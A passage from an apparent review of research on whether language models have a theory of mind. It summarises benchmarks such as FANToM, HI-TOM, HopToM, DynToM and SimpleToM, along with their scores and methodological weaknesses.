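Pi and colleagues conclude that the model failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. This is plausible, although the sentence that helped most almost states what Anna believes. Their conclusion also doesn't explain why GPT-4 usually got Kosinski's open-container control right, since that story says that Sam opens the bag and looks inside but not that she recognises the popcorn.

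### Irony, hints and faux pas

False beliefs are only a small part of theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used five tests that psychologists give to people, and wrote new items for the four whose items were already public. They ran each test fifteen times on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, and compared the results with those of 250 people, about fifty per test.

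People and models made almost no mistakes on the false-belief test. The hinting test uses indirect requests, such as a friend's remark that it is a bit hot in a room with a closed window. In the Strange Stories test, a character lies, jokes or bluffs, and the reader explains why. GPT-4 scored higher than people on both of these tests and on a test of irony.

The fifth test was about faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B was almost perfect, although it was the weakest model on most of the other tests.

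Shapira and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 scored only 27% on faux pas stories, and took this as evidence against robust theory of mind. But in the later study, the GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses. Usually they answered that the story did not give enough information to tell. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models could not infer what Lisa knew, they could generate the right explanation but not rank it above others, or they did rank it highest but were too cautious to commit to it.

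To find out, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. This fits with caution, but "didn't know" was the right answer to every item, so a model that always assumes ignorance would have done just as well. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six more stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, and in the neutral version it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one in which the speaker seemed to know, so its near-perfect score on the original test had probably come from a tendency to assume ignorance.

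The evidence therefore suggests that GPT-4's original answer reflected caution rather than inability. That answer was arguably right, since nothing in the story establishes what Lisa knew. But human readers do commit to an answer, and in conversation people often have to act on such guesses. Strachan and colleagues think this difference is important because people use theory of mind to reduce their uncertainty about others, whereas GPT-4 could make the inference but did not use it that way unless asked.

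### The altered stories, three years on

Strachan and colleagues also gave 757 people stories with alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly again, but people failed on half of the alterations too. This weakens the assumption that such changes are trivial for anyone who has a theory of mind. A model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks a theory of mind if many adults would make the same mistake.

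de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated Ullman's experiment with reasoning models. Since his stories had been public for years, they wrote a new one for each alteration, and they report results for seven of the eight, with two questions each. An answer earned full credit if the conclusion and the reasoning were right, and half credit if the model came close or corrected itself when asked why. The table gives the average for each pair of questions.

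| Alteration | Claude, thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, not thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a wrong label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Character cannot read | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Friend explains the wrong label | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Character wrote the label | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
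| Object moved from *on* one thing to *on* another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Newer models have little trouble with most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed. Claude can be tested with its extended reasoning on or off. It scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without, excluding the two alterations it failed either way. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Without extended reasoning, Claude answered that the label would override his memory, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already produce, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

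The other two failures concern what a person can see when entering a room. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude listed these events correctly, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that people realise the flower would be in plain view by picturing the scene, which is harder to do from text alone.

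The wording of the stories may also partly explain the result. In Ullman's version with "on", John looks around the room, whereas Adu only enters, and the story adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader might conclude that Adu has not yet noticed the flower. Another item is also unclear, because the model must say which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign, and the story doesn't give enough information to tell. With only one story per alteration, a single unclear item can account for a whole row of the table. The result also applies only to these models, most of which date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

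### Larger collections of stories

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found a similar weakness. The researchers adapted 46 kinds of task from psychology into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and gave them to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The models answered with a single letter, and the researchers asked every question five times with the options in different orders, because models sometimes favour options in certain positions.

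Models from the Llama 2 family, released in 2023, scored between 45% and 55%. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On items about emotions, desires and non-literal language, most scores were between 80% and 95%. But on items about perception, such as what somebody else can see from where they stand, the median was about 20%. This is slightly worse than guessing, so the models probably made a consistent mistake, such as answering from the wrong person's viewpoint.

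Tong and colleagues also compared tasks from earlier benchmarks with tasks that were new to model testing. Average accuracy on most of the earlier tasks was between 90% and 100%, so they can hardly separate good models any more. Accuracy varied much more across the new tasks, and many had an average below 60%. Models averaged about 60% on one of the new tasks, the yummy-yucky task, which psychologists designed for small children and which requires understanding that other people may like different foods.

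One weakness of *CogToM* is that GPT-5.1 generated much of the material. When the model's answer differed from the human annotators', the team revised or discarded the item. This probably removed some bad questions, but it may also have removed good ones that GPT-5.1 got wrong, which would inflate its score and perhaps those of similar models.

The Strange Stories have also become too easy. In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (2026), Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues tested five models on an adapted version that varied the number of useful clues and included some distracting information. The older and smaller models depended heavily on the clues, while GPT-4o did about as well as people even in the hardest condition. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), all 120 of GPT-5's open-ended answers to eight of the stories were correct.

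The few remaining errors are often debatable. De Haan and colleagues used a story in which a boy is cleaning the kitchen for his father when a bag of flour explodes all over it. The father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that he had not seen the flour yet. Most people would call this answer wrong because they imagine a kitchen covered in flour, but the story does not rule out the models' reading.

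### Which objections from 2023 still hold

In the few altered stories that de Haan and colleagues tried, reasoning models coped with characters who could not read, friends who helped and labels that the characters had written themselves. The claim that models fail as soon as a familiar story changes is therefore mostly out of date. Models still have trouble with perception, and *CogToM* provides far more evidence of this than the altered stories do. This is a substantial gap, because working out what a person can see, and therefore knows, is part of theory of mind by most definitions.

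Kosinski, Strachan and colleagues, and de Haan and colleagues all used new stories, so memorised wording is a weak explanation for the models' successes, though memorised plots are harder to rule out. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers may have trained models on false-belief tasks. Such training should make a model attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance in a story with a transparent container. They recommend tests whose structure, as well as names and objects, differs from anything in the published literature.

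There is some evidence of the bias that Pang and colleagues predict. De Haan and colleagues reprint Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues' results from reworded Sally-Anne stories, some with true beliefs. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right about every false belief but only 36% of the true ones. A smaller model, o3-mini, scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones at its lowest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, it scored 99.5% on false beliefs but 28.5% on true ones, so longer reasoning made it much more likely to treat a character as mistaken. The full o1 model did not show this trend, and training on such tasks is only one possible cause of the bias. But o3-mini at its highest setting would have seemed nearly perfect on a test made up entirely of false-belief stories, so Kosinski's true-belief controls are still necessary.

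## Keeping track of who knows what, and of beliefs about beliefs

In most false-belief stories, one character misses one event. Ordinary group conversation is more complicated, because people come and go, hear things second-hand and have to guess what everyone else has heard. To follow it, a listener must keep track of what each person knows, and sometimes of what each person thinks the others know.

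### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from 256 conversations that an older OpenAI model wrote. In each, several characters make small talk about topics such as pets or travelling. One character leaves, for instance to get coffee, and the others keep talking. In one conversation, Kailey is away when the others learn that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever, and nobody repeats the breed after she returns.

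The model reads the whole conversation, including the part that Kailey missed, and answers three types of question:

- **Belief:** What breed would Kailey think the dog is? (She doesn't know.)
- **Answerability:** Who knows the correct answer to the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" (Linda, David and Sally.) The model has to find the breed itself and then work out who heard it.
- **Information access:** Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? (The same three people.) Here the model only has to work out who heard it.

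The model answers the belief question once in its own words and once by choosing between two options. For the other two types of question, it lists the people who know and also answers yes or no for each person.

All of these questions depend on Kailey having been out of the room. A model that has kept track of this should get them all right, so one that gets only some right may have relied on something else, such as matching words. Kim and colleagues therefore report a strict "All" score, which leaves out the free-form belief question and counts a set of questions as correct only if the model answers every other question in it correctly.

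In 2023, GPT-4 had the highest "All" score among the models, at 12.3%. Prompting one version of GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score to 26.6%. Graduate students scored 87.5%, but on only 32 sets, of which they got 28 right. They also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

Lukas Frei repeated the test in June 2026 on a sample of 174 of the 870 sets, with a small language model as the grader. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. These scores are a large improvement in under three years but still well below the students' score. The models did much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something.

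In one of the two error patterns Frei describes, a model treated a latecomer as having heard the whole conversation. For example, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about the village.

At other times, a model underestimated what people knew. In another conversation, Tatianna describes how she uses her hard experiences to help others, and Jada praises her for turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash hears all of this, but GPT-5.5 answered as though only an explicit statement could change what Cash believed. Errors like this led models to leave people out of their lists of who knew something. In 2023, the more common mistake was to include people who did not know. Step-by-step prompting reduced that mistake but made most models leave out more people who did know.

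Some of the questions are also faulty. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina does not know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as reasonable. Frei does not estimate how common such items are. They probably don't explain the whole gap between models and people, since the students presumably lost marks on faulty items too.

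### Questions with more layers

FANToM also has second-order questions, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the breed. Most of the 2023 models did better on these than on first-order questions, even though second-order questions ought to be harder. One version of GPT-4 got 63.0% of the second-order questions right and only 49.1% of the first-order ones. An extra layer in the wording evidently does not always make a question harder, which is a problem for tests that measure difficulty by the number of layers.

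He, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed *HI-TOM* to test reasoning about beliefs up to the fourth order. A program writes stories in which five characters enter a room, take turns to move an object or leave it where it is, and go out one by one. In half the stories, characters then make false claims about where the object is, either to everyone or in private. A listener believes a claim only if the speaker left the room after the listener, and so might have seen more.

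GPT-4 averaged 59% on these stories. Its score fell much more steeply as the order of the questions rose when an answer counted only if all the lower-order answers about the same story were also correct. Under this stricter rule, its score was almost perfect on where the object really was and close to zero on fourth-order questions.

Newer models do better. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 80% with step-by-step prompting. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to errors in the answer key, because each of the 600 questions appears twice, and for 138 of them the two copies have different official answers.

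In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4 with adults instead of children. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel. More than 29,000 people in the UK each judged one statement. The researchers count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their order numbers are one higher than those elsewhere in this section.

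| Order, counting the reader | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |

GPT-4's lead at sixth order, which attracted attention, is not statistically significant, though people's lead at fifth order is. Each row covers only fourteen statements, which GPT-4 judged under four slightly different conditions. Street and colleagues also scored people in an unusual way, counting a statement as correctly answered if most of the people who saw it were right. The 82% therefore does not measure how well a typical person did.

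It is also strange that people did better at fifth order than at fourth, and that GPT-4 did better at sixth than at fourth. Street and colleagues suggest that people might use a different mental process at fifth order, and that GPT-4 might have learned the pattern from human text. But perhaps the statements with more layers were not harder.

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stories harder. Their system, ExploreToM, builds a story a few events at a time and keeps an exact record of what each character knows. After each addition, it questions the model being tested, then continues mainly with the versions about which the model answers wrongly. Characters can secretly watch an event, or miss it because they are looking at their phones.

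A search for stories that GPT-4o would find difficult found one kind on which it answered only 9% of the questions correctly. The figure doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary stories. GPT-4o scored 61% on a broader sample of the stories the search selected.

GPT-4o's errors often apparently came from failing to follow the events themselves, rather than from misjudging what the characters knew or believed. It was right only 37% of the time when every character would have given the same answer, compared with 58% when their answers would have differed.

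Sclar and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on their stories. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older collection of Sally-Anne stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but stayed close to zero on FANToM. They attribute the low FANToM score to the length of its conversations. The training may also have taught the model to handle one type of story rather than to track knowledge in general.

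### Counting events instead of layers

You et al. offer an explanation for why extra layers of belief do not always make a question harder. Their example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", is a fourth-order question because it contains four nested beliefs. But if all four people watched the cake go into the fridge, and saw each other watching, a reader can ignore three of the names and still correctly answer "the fridge".

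To measure how much a question really requires, the researchers first turn the story into a list of perspective records, one for each event that changes what somebody believes. For the cake, each record contains:

1. the location that the event suggests, which may be false if somebody lies or makes a mistake;
2. the people whose own belief about the cake changes;
3. the people who have this information, and who knows that they have it.

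The third item distinguishes two people who watch an event together from one person who secretly watches another. It can also include people who the others wrongly think were watching.

Next, the researchers split the question into prefixes, which start with the first name and add one name at a time. Here the prefixes are Amy, Amy–Ben, Amy–Ben–Carol and Amy–Ben–Carol–Dan. For each prefix, they find the latest event that determines the corresponding belief. For example, what Amy thinks Ben thinks depends on the latest relevant event that Amy saw and believes Ben saw too.

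The effective order, r, is the number of different events that this search finds. If sⱼ is the latest event that settles prefix j, and the question has k nested beliefs, then

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

The value of r ranges from 1 to k. A question has full effective order if r = k, which means each layer depends on a different event.

In the simple story, everyone watches the cake go into the fridge and nothing else happens. That one event settles all four prefixes, so r = 1. A longer story gives the same question an effective order of 4:

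| Event | Who sees it | Prefix that it settles | Answer for that prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amy puts the cake in a tin | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Amy–Ben–Carol–Dan | Tin |
| 2. Dan leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge | Amy, Ben, Carol | Amy–Ben–Carol | Fridge |
| 3. Carol leaves, and Amy moves it to the cupboard | Amy, Ben | Amy–Ben | Cupboard |
| 4. Ben leaves, and Amy moves it to a crate | Amy | Amy | Crate |

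Amy knows the cake is in the crate. She thinks Ben thinks it is in the cupboard, and she thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the fridge. The answer to the full question is the tin, because event 1 is the last event that all four people saw together. The four prefixes depend on four different events, so r = 4.

Even in this story, a reader could find the tin by considering only where Dan last saw the cake. This shortcut fails if Dan watches event 4 through the window unnoticed, because he then believes that the cake is in the crate, but the answer is still the tin. Full effective order therefore does not guarantee that a reader has worked through every layer, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

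### What the older tests were measuring

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of questions at the highest level of three existing tests.

| Test | Highest order | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have full effective order. The others fall short most often because a newly added character saw the same event that had already settled the previous layer. In other cases, the characters saw different events but the object did not move in between, or a single public claim settled several layers at once. 85% of the fourth-order answers also match either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real final location, so a model can get many of these questions right without following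 all four layers.

In a separate audit, the researchers used a language model to identify the relevant events in the stories by Street and colleagues. By their count, the sixth-order statements contain only three or four nested mental states and have an average effective order of 2. No statement in the test has an effective order above 3. The fourth-order and fifth-order statements both average 1.5, so there was little reason to expect people to do worse at fifth order. This audit is less certain than the others because many of the statements concern wishes and emotions, and the method was designed for beliefs about facts. Even so, GPT-4's score of 93% is weak evidence that it could follow six levels of mental states.

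### HopToM

You and colleagues then wrote their own test, HopToM, planning who would know what before they wrote the stories. Its 100 scenarios include deception, misunderstandings and news that arrives late, and each is written once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. Each text comes with five questions of full effective order, from first to fifth, and four easier control questions. The model answers in its own words.

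The table shows the percentage of full-order questions answered correctly. The "four models" results are averages across Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash. The results for direct answers cover all the texts, while those for step-by-step prompting and HopTrace cover only the narratives.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answers | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
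| Four models, direct answers | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Four models, step-by-step prompting | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Four models, HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| People, unable to reread | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The direct answers understate what the models can do, because the researchers did not ask the models to reason first. Step-by-step prompting nearly doubled the average at fourth order. With extended thinking, the four models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The sharp fall to 20.0% therefore describes answers given without prior reasoning, although the models still made many mistakes when they reasoned first.

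The human results are not a fair comparison, because the twenty people read three stories each and could not look back at them, while the models had the full text. People answered four of the sixty fourth-order questions correctly (6.7%), compared with 41.7% of the fourth-order controls, so full effective order does seem to make questions harder for people. The evidence for models is less clear. GPT-6 Sol also did better on the controls, though by a smaller margin, but the other three models did badly on both kinds of question. Something else must have contributed to their errors, such as the length of the stories or the wording of the questions.

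The answer format also matters a great deal for one model, Claude Opus 5.5. When You and colleagues offered seven options, its score on the full-order questions about the narratives rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed (55.4% to 55.6%). Options can help a model rule out wrong answers, but this does not explain why Claude gained so much more than the other models. Because the order of these two models reverses between formats, a ranking based on only one format would be misleading.

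In HopTrace, the researchers' method for improving the answers, a language model reads the story once and writes the perspective records, and an ordinary program then looks up the latest event for each prefix. When the researchers gave the program correct records for 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when language models wrote the records. The errors on these questions therefore came from misreading who saw what, not from the nesting. When the models also used extended thinking, HopTrace answered 83.2% of fourth-order questions and 85.8% of fifth-order questions correctly.

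These scores measure the model and the program together, since the program does the nested reasoning. HopTrace is still useful evidence about where the models go wrong. They are fairly good at recording who witnessed each event, but worse at choosing the right event for a long chain of names. Two smaller models that the researchers examined more closely often answered a question that used only the first part of the chain. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's errors and 50% of Qwen3-32B's matched the answer to a shorter question of this kind.

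### Beliefs that change over time

People also change their minds, and a listener may need to remember what they used to think. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, a test that follows characters through five connected scenes. Some questions are about a character's belief, emotion, intention or action in a single scene, and others are about whether, why or how it changed between scenes.

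Ten graduate students averaged 77.7% and GPT-4o averaged 64.0%. GPT-4o was almost as good as the students at identifying a belief in a single scene (80.9% compared with 83.8%), and better than them at identifying emotions, intentions and actions. But it was much worse than them on changes in belief, scoring 44.5% compared with their 77.6%.

Newer models have largely closed this gap. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong (2026) tested Gemini-3.8-Flash on 1,420 of DynToM's 78,100 questions, and it got 84.35% right. Their own system, which keeps a running record of how a character interprets events and feels about them, got 96.48%.

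Scores this far above the students' average are hard to interpret, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the stories and planned the mental states on which the answer key is based. In one example, John first feels inferior and later feels respected. The option marked correct explains the change by Beverly's praise of his expertise, and one marked wrong explains it by his demonstration of his skills. But a person might reasonably think the demonstration earned him the praise. A language model may be better than people at guessing which reason another language model chose.

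*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) separates what a character believes now from what the character believed before. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that same-day booking is possible. Ben, the manager, explains that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The model has to say what Alex believed before Ben's explanation, what Alex believes after it and when the belief changed.

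Six models averaged 63.9% on questions about a character's current beliefs but only 27.7% on earlier beliefs, where random guessing would get 25%. They identified when the belief changed 67.5% of the time, so forgetting that it had changed cannot be the main reason. Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.1% on earlier beliefs, so it must have preferred a particular wrong answer, most likely the character's new belief. This would be a practical problem for an assistant that has to explain a misunderstanding, because it could not explain why Alex tried to book on the day if it remembered only that Alex now knows the rule.

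Nguyen and colleagues tested six models, all fairly old or small, and no people. The best model, Llama 3.3-70B, scored 40.9% on questions about earlier beliefs. Human scores would be useful because psychologists have found that new information also makes it harder for people to recall what they or others used to believe.

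## Predicting what people intend and what they will do

Most of the tests so far only require the model to state what somebody believes. People usually work out what others believe for a purpose, such as predicting what they will do. They also infer what someone wants from what that person does.

### From belief to behaviour

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test whether a model can use a belief that it has correctly identified. One of their stories is about Mary and the mouldy Pringles, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use in their measure of AGI. Here the model answers three questions about it:

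- **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the Pringles or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement:** She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The mental-state question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to state what someone believes or knows. The behaviour and judgement questions test applied theory of mind, the ability to use an understanding of that mental state to predict or judge what the person does.

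The test has 1,147 two-sentence stories set in everyday situations, such as buying something second-hand that has a hidden flaw. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all considered valid. The stories don't use words like "notice" and "believe", which might signal to a model that what someone knows matters.

The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 covers 21 models. These are the results for some of the strongest:

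| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |

Llama-3.1-405B scored 10% on judgement, where guessing would score 50%, so it was making a consistent mistake. It usually called the character's behaviour unreasonable, presumably because it judged the character by what the reader knows. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

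GPT-4o made the same mistake in its written reasoning about another story, in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, because helping with the toolbox would risk a bite. Its reasoning did not account for the neighbour having no way of knowing about the snake.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the difference as a number:

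explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

GPT-5's gap is 46.3 percentage points, which is 98.5 minus the average of its behaviour and judgement scores (52.2). A small gap is not always a good sign, because a model can be equally bad at both kinds of question.

### Missing ability or unused ability

In tests by Saxena and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. The model may be unable to predict an action from a belief, or it may be able to but do so only when something prompts it.

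When the researchers reminded the model of the character's mental state before asking about behaviour, its accuracy rose to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had found the same effect in larger models. When they included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer to the mental-state question in the prompt, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%. Telling it to think step by step raised the scores to only 77.2% and 39.4%.

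Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore infer the action from the belief but often did not take the belief into account, which explains most of its gap. This explanation works less well for GPT-4o, which judged behaviour correctly only 42.2% of the time even with the reminder. It also doesn't fully fit Llama-3.1-8B. An example question with its answer raised that model's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

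A reminder also removes part of the task, because applied theory of mind includes recognising that Mary's ignorance matters. An assistant that needs this pointed out will often make mistakes in conversation, however well it does when prompted.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Saxena and colleagues tested only three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same test and got quite different scores (88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement), so the results depend a good deal on how researchers present and score the questions.

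In every story, the character is also unaware of the key fact, so a model that always answered "no" to the mental-state question would get full marks. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, scored 91.8% on mental states but 22.1% on behaviour. Adding stories in which the character knows the key fact would solve this problem, as Kosinski's true-belief controls did for false-belief tasks.

GPT-5's results suggest that larger models have the gap too. But GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may have narrowed it.

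### From behaviour to intention

Someone who watches a person act can work out their goal by considering which goals would have made the action likely. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, and *AutoToM* (2025) credits the approach to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely a person with that goal is to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

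Suppose Nora gets up from her desk in the afternoon. A colleague thinks there is a 60% chance she wants coffee, a 30% chance she is going to the printer and a 10% chance she is leaving for the day. Nora picks up her coat and turns left, towards the printer and the exit. She could also reach the coffee machine that way, but it would take longer.

| Goal | Chance beforehand | Chance of turning left, given the goal | Chance after she turns left | Chance of taking her coat, given the goal | Chance after both actions |
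|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 60% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Printer | 30% | 90% | 56% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Leaving | 10% | 90% | 19% | 90% | 67.5% |

The products for the left turn are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives 25%, 56% and 19%. Leaving was the least likely goal at first, but after both actions it is by far the most likely.

The chance of each action comes from a model of how people plan. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) is one example. Its model assumes that people usually choose actions that make their goal cheap to reach:

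P(action | belief, goal) = exp(−β × cost of action) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible actions

The cost of an action is the estimated cost of the best plan that starts with it, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the action with the lowest cost. If turning left adds one minute to Nora's trip to the coffee machine and β is 1.39 per minute, the formula gives a 20% chance that she turns left, as in the table. If β were zero, she would choose at random.

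Nora's actions depend on what she believes as well as what she wants, so an observer can infer both. For instance, if she goes to where the coffee machine stood until yesterday, she probably wants coffee and hasn't heard that the machine has moved.

A formal model of this general kind can come close to people's judgements. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw someone's first action and judged which of two final arrangements the person was trying to achieve. In other trials, they saw the final arrangement and judged which action had come first. The paper's model, GenEA, correlated .88 with participants' answers, more strongly than any alternative.

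Inverse planning requires someone to list the possible goals and actions. That list is short in the office example, but in everyday life it has no obvious end. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests skip this step, and uses a language model to suggest what else a person could have done. A separate language-model component then estimates the desire, risk and physical effort involved in each alternative.

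*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest what a person's preferences might be and how likely each action would be under them. It then compares the model's conclusions with those of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. This tells us more than checking for a single right answer, because it can reveal a model that picks the right goal but is much too sure of it. However, the exact program is a good standard only if its assumptions about how people plan are right.

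### Working out what a user wants

The action an assistant has to interpret is often a request, and requests are often vague. The assistant can guess what the user wants, look for more information or ask the user.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and wrote six vaguer versions of each, with either the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. For instance, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

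When the goal was unclear, the proportion of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were unclear, the agents mostly finished the work but broke rules along the way. Task completion fell by only 2.1 points, while the proportion of runs that complied with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

Huang and colleagues scored every version against the full set of rules, including rules the agent had never seen. A sensible person would break some of those too, so the fall in compliance does not show that the agents were bad at inferring intentions. The test is a better measure of the harm vague instructions cause than of insight into what users want.

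Researchers can also count how often a model asks clarifying questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each did 100 sessions of workplace tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question around halfway through the work, when a wrong guess could already have wasted a lot of effort.

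Asking more often isn't necessarily better. In *LHAW* (2026), an AI judge checked the models' questions for faults. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and the Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. The most common fault across models was packing several questions into one. Huang and colleagues also found that the rate of clarifying questions varied more between harnesses than between models.

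Some models answer a question directly even when they can recognise that it is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) used factual questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked the questions themselves, they nearly always answered without seeking clarification. Even the models that sought it most often, from the Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

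This looks much like the gap in SimpleToM, but it has some of the same problems. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so their apparent awareness was partly a tendency to answer yes. The models were also old, and the newest came from the GPT-4.1 family.

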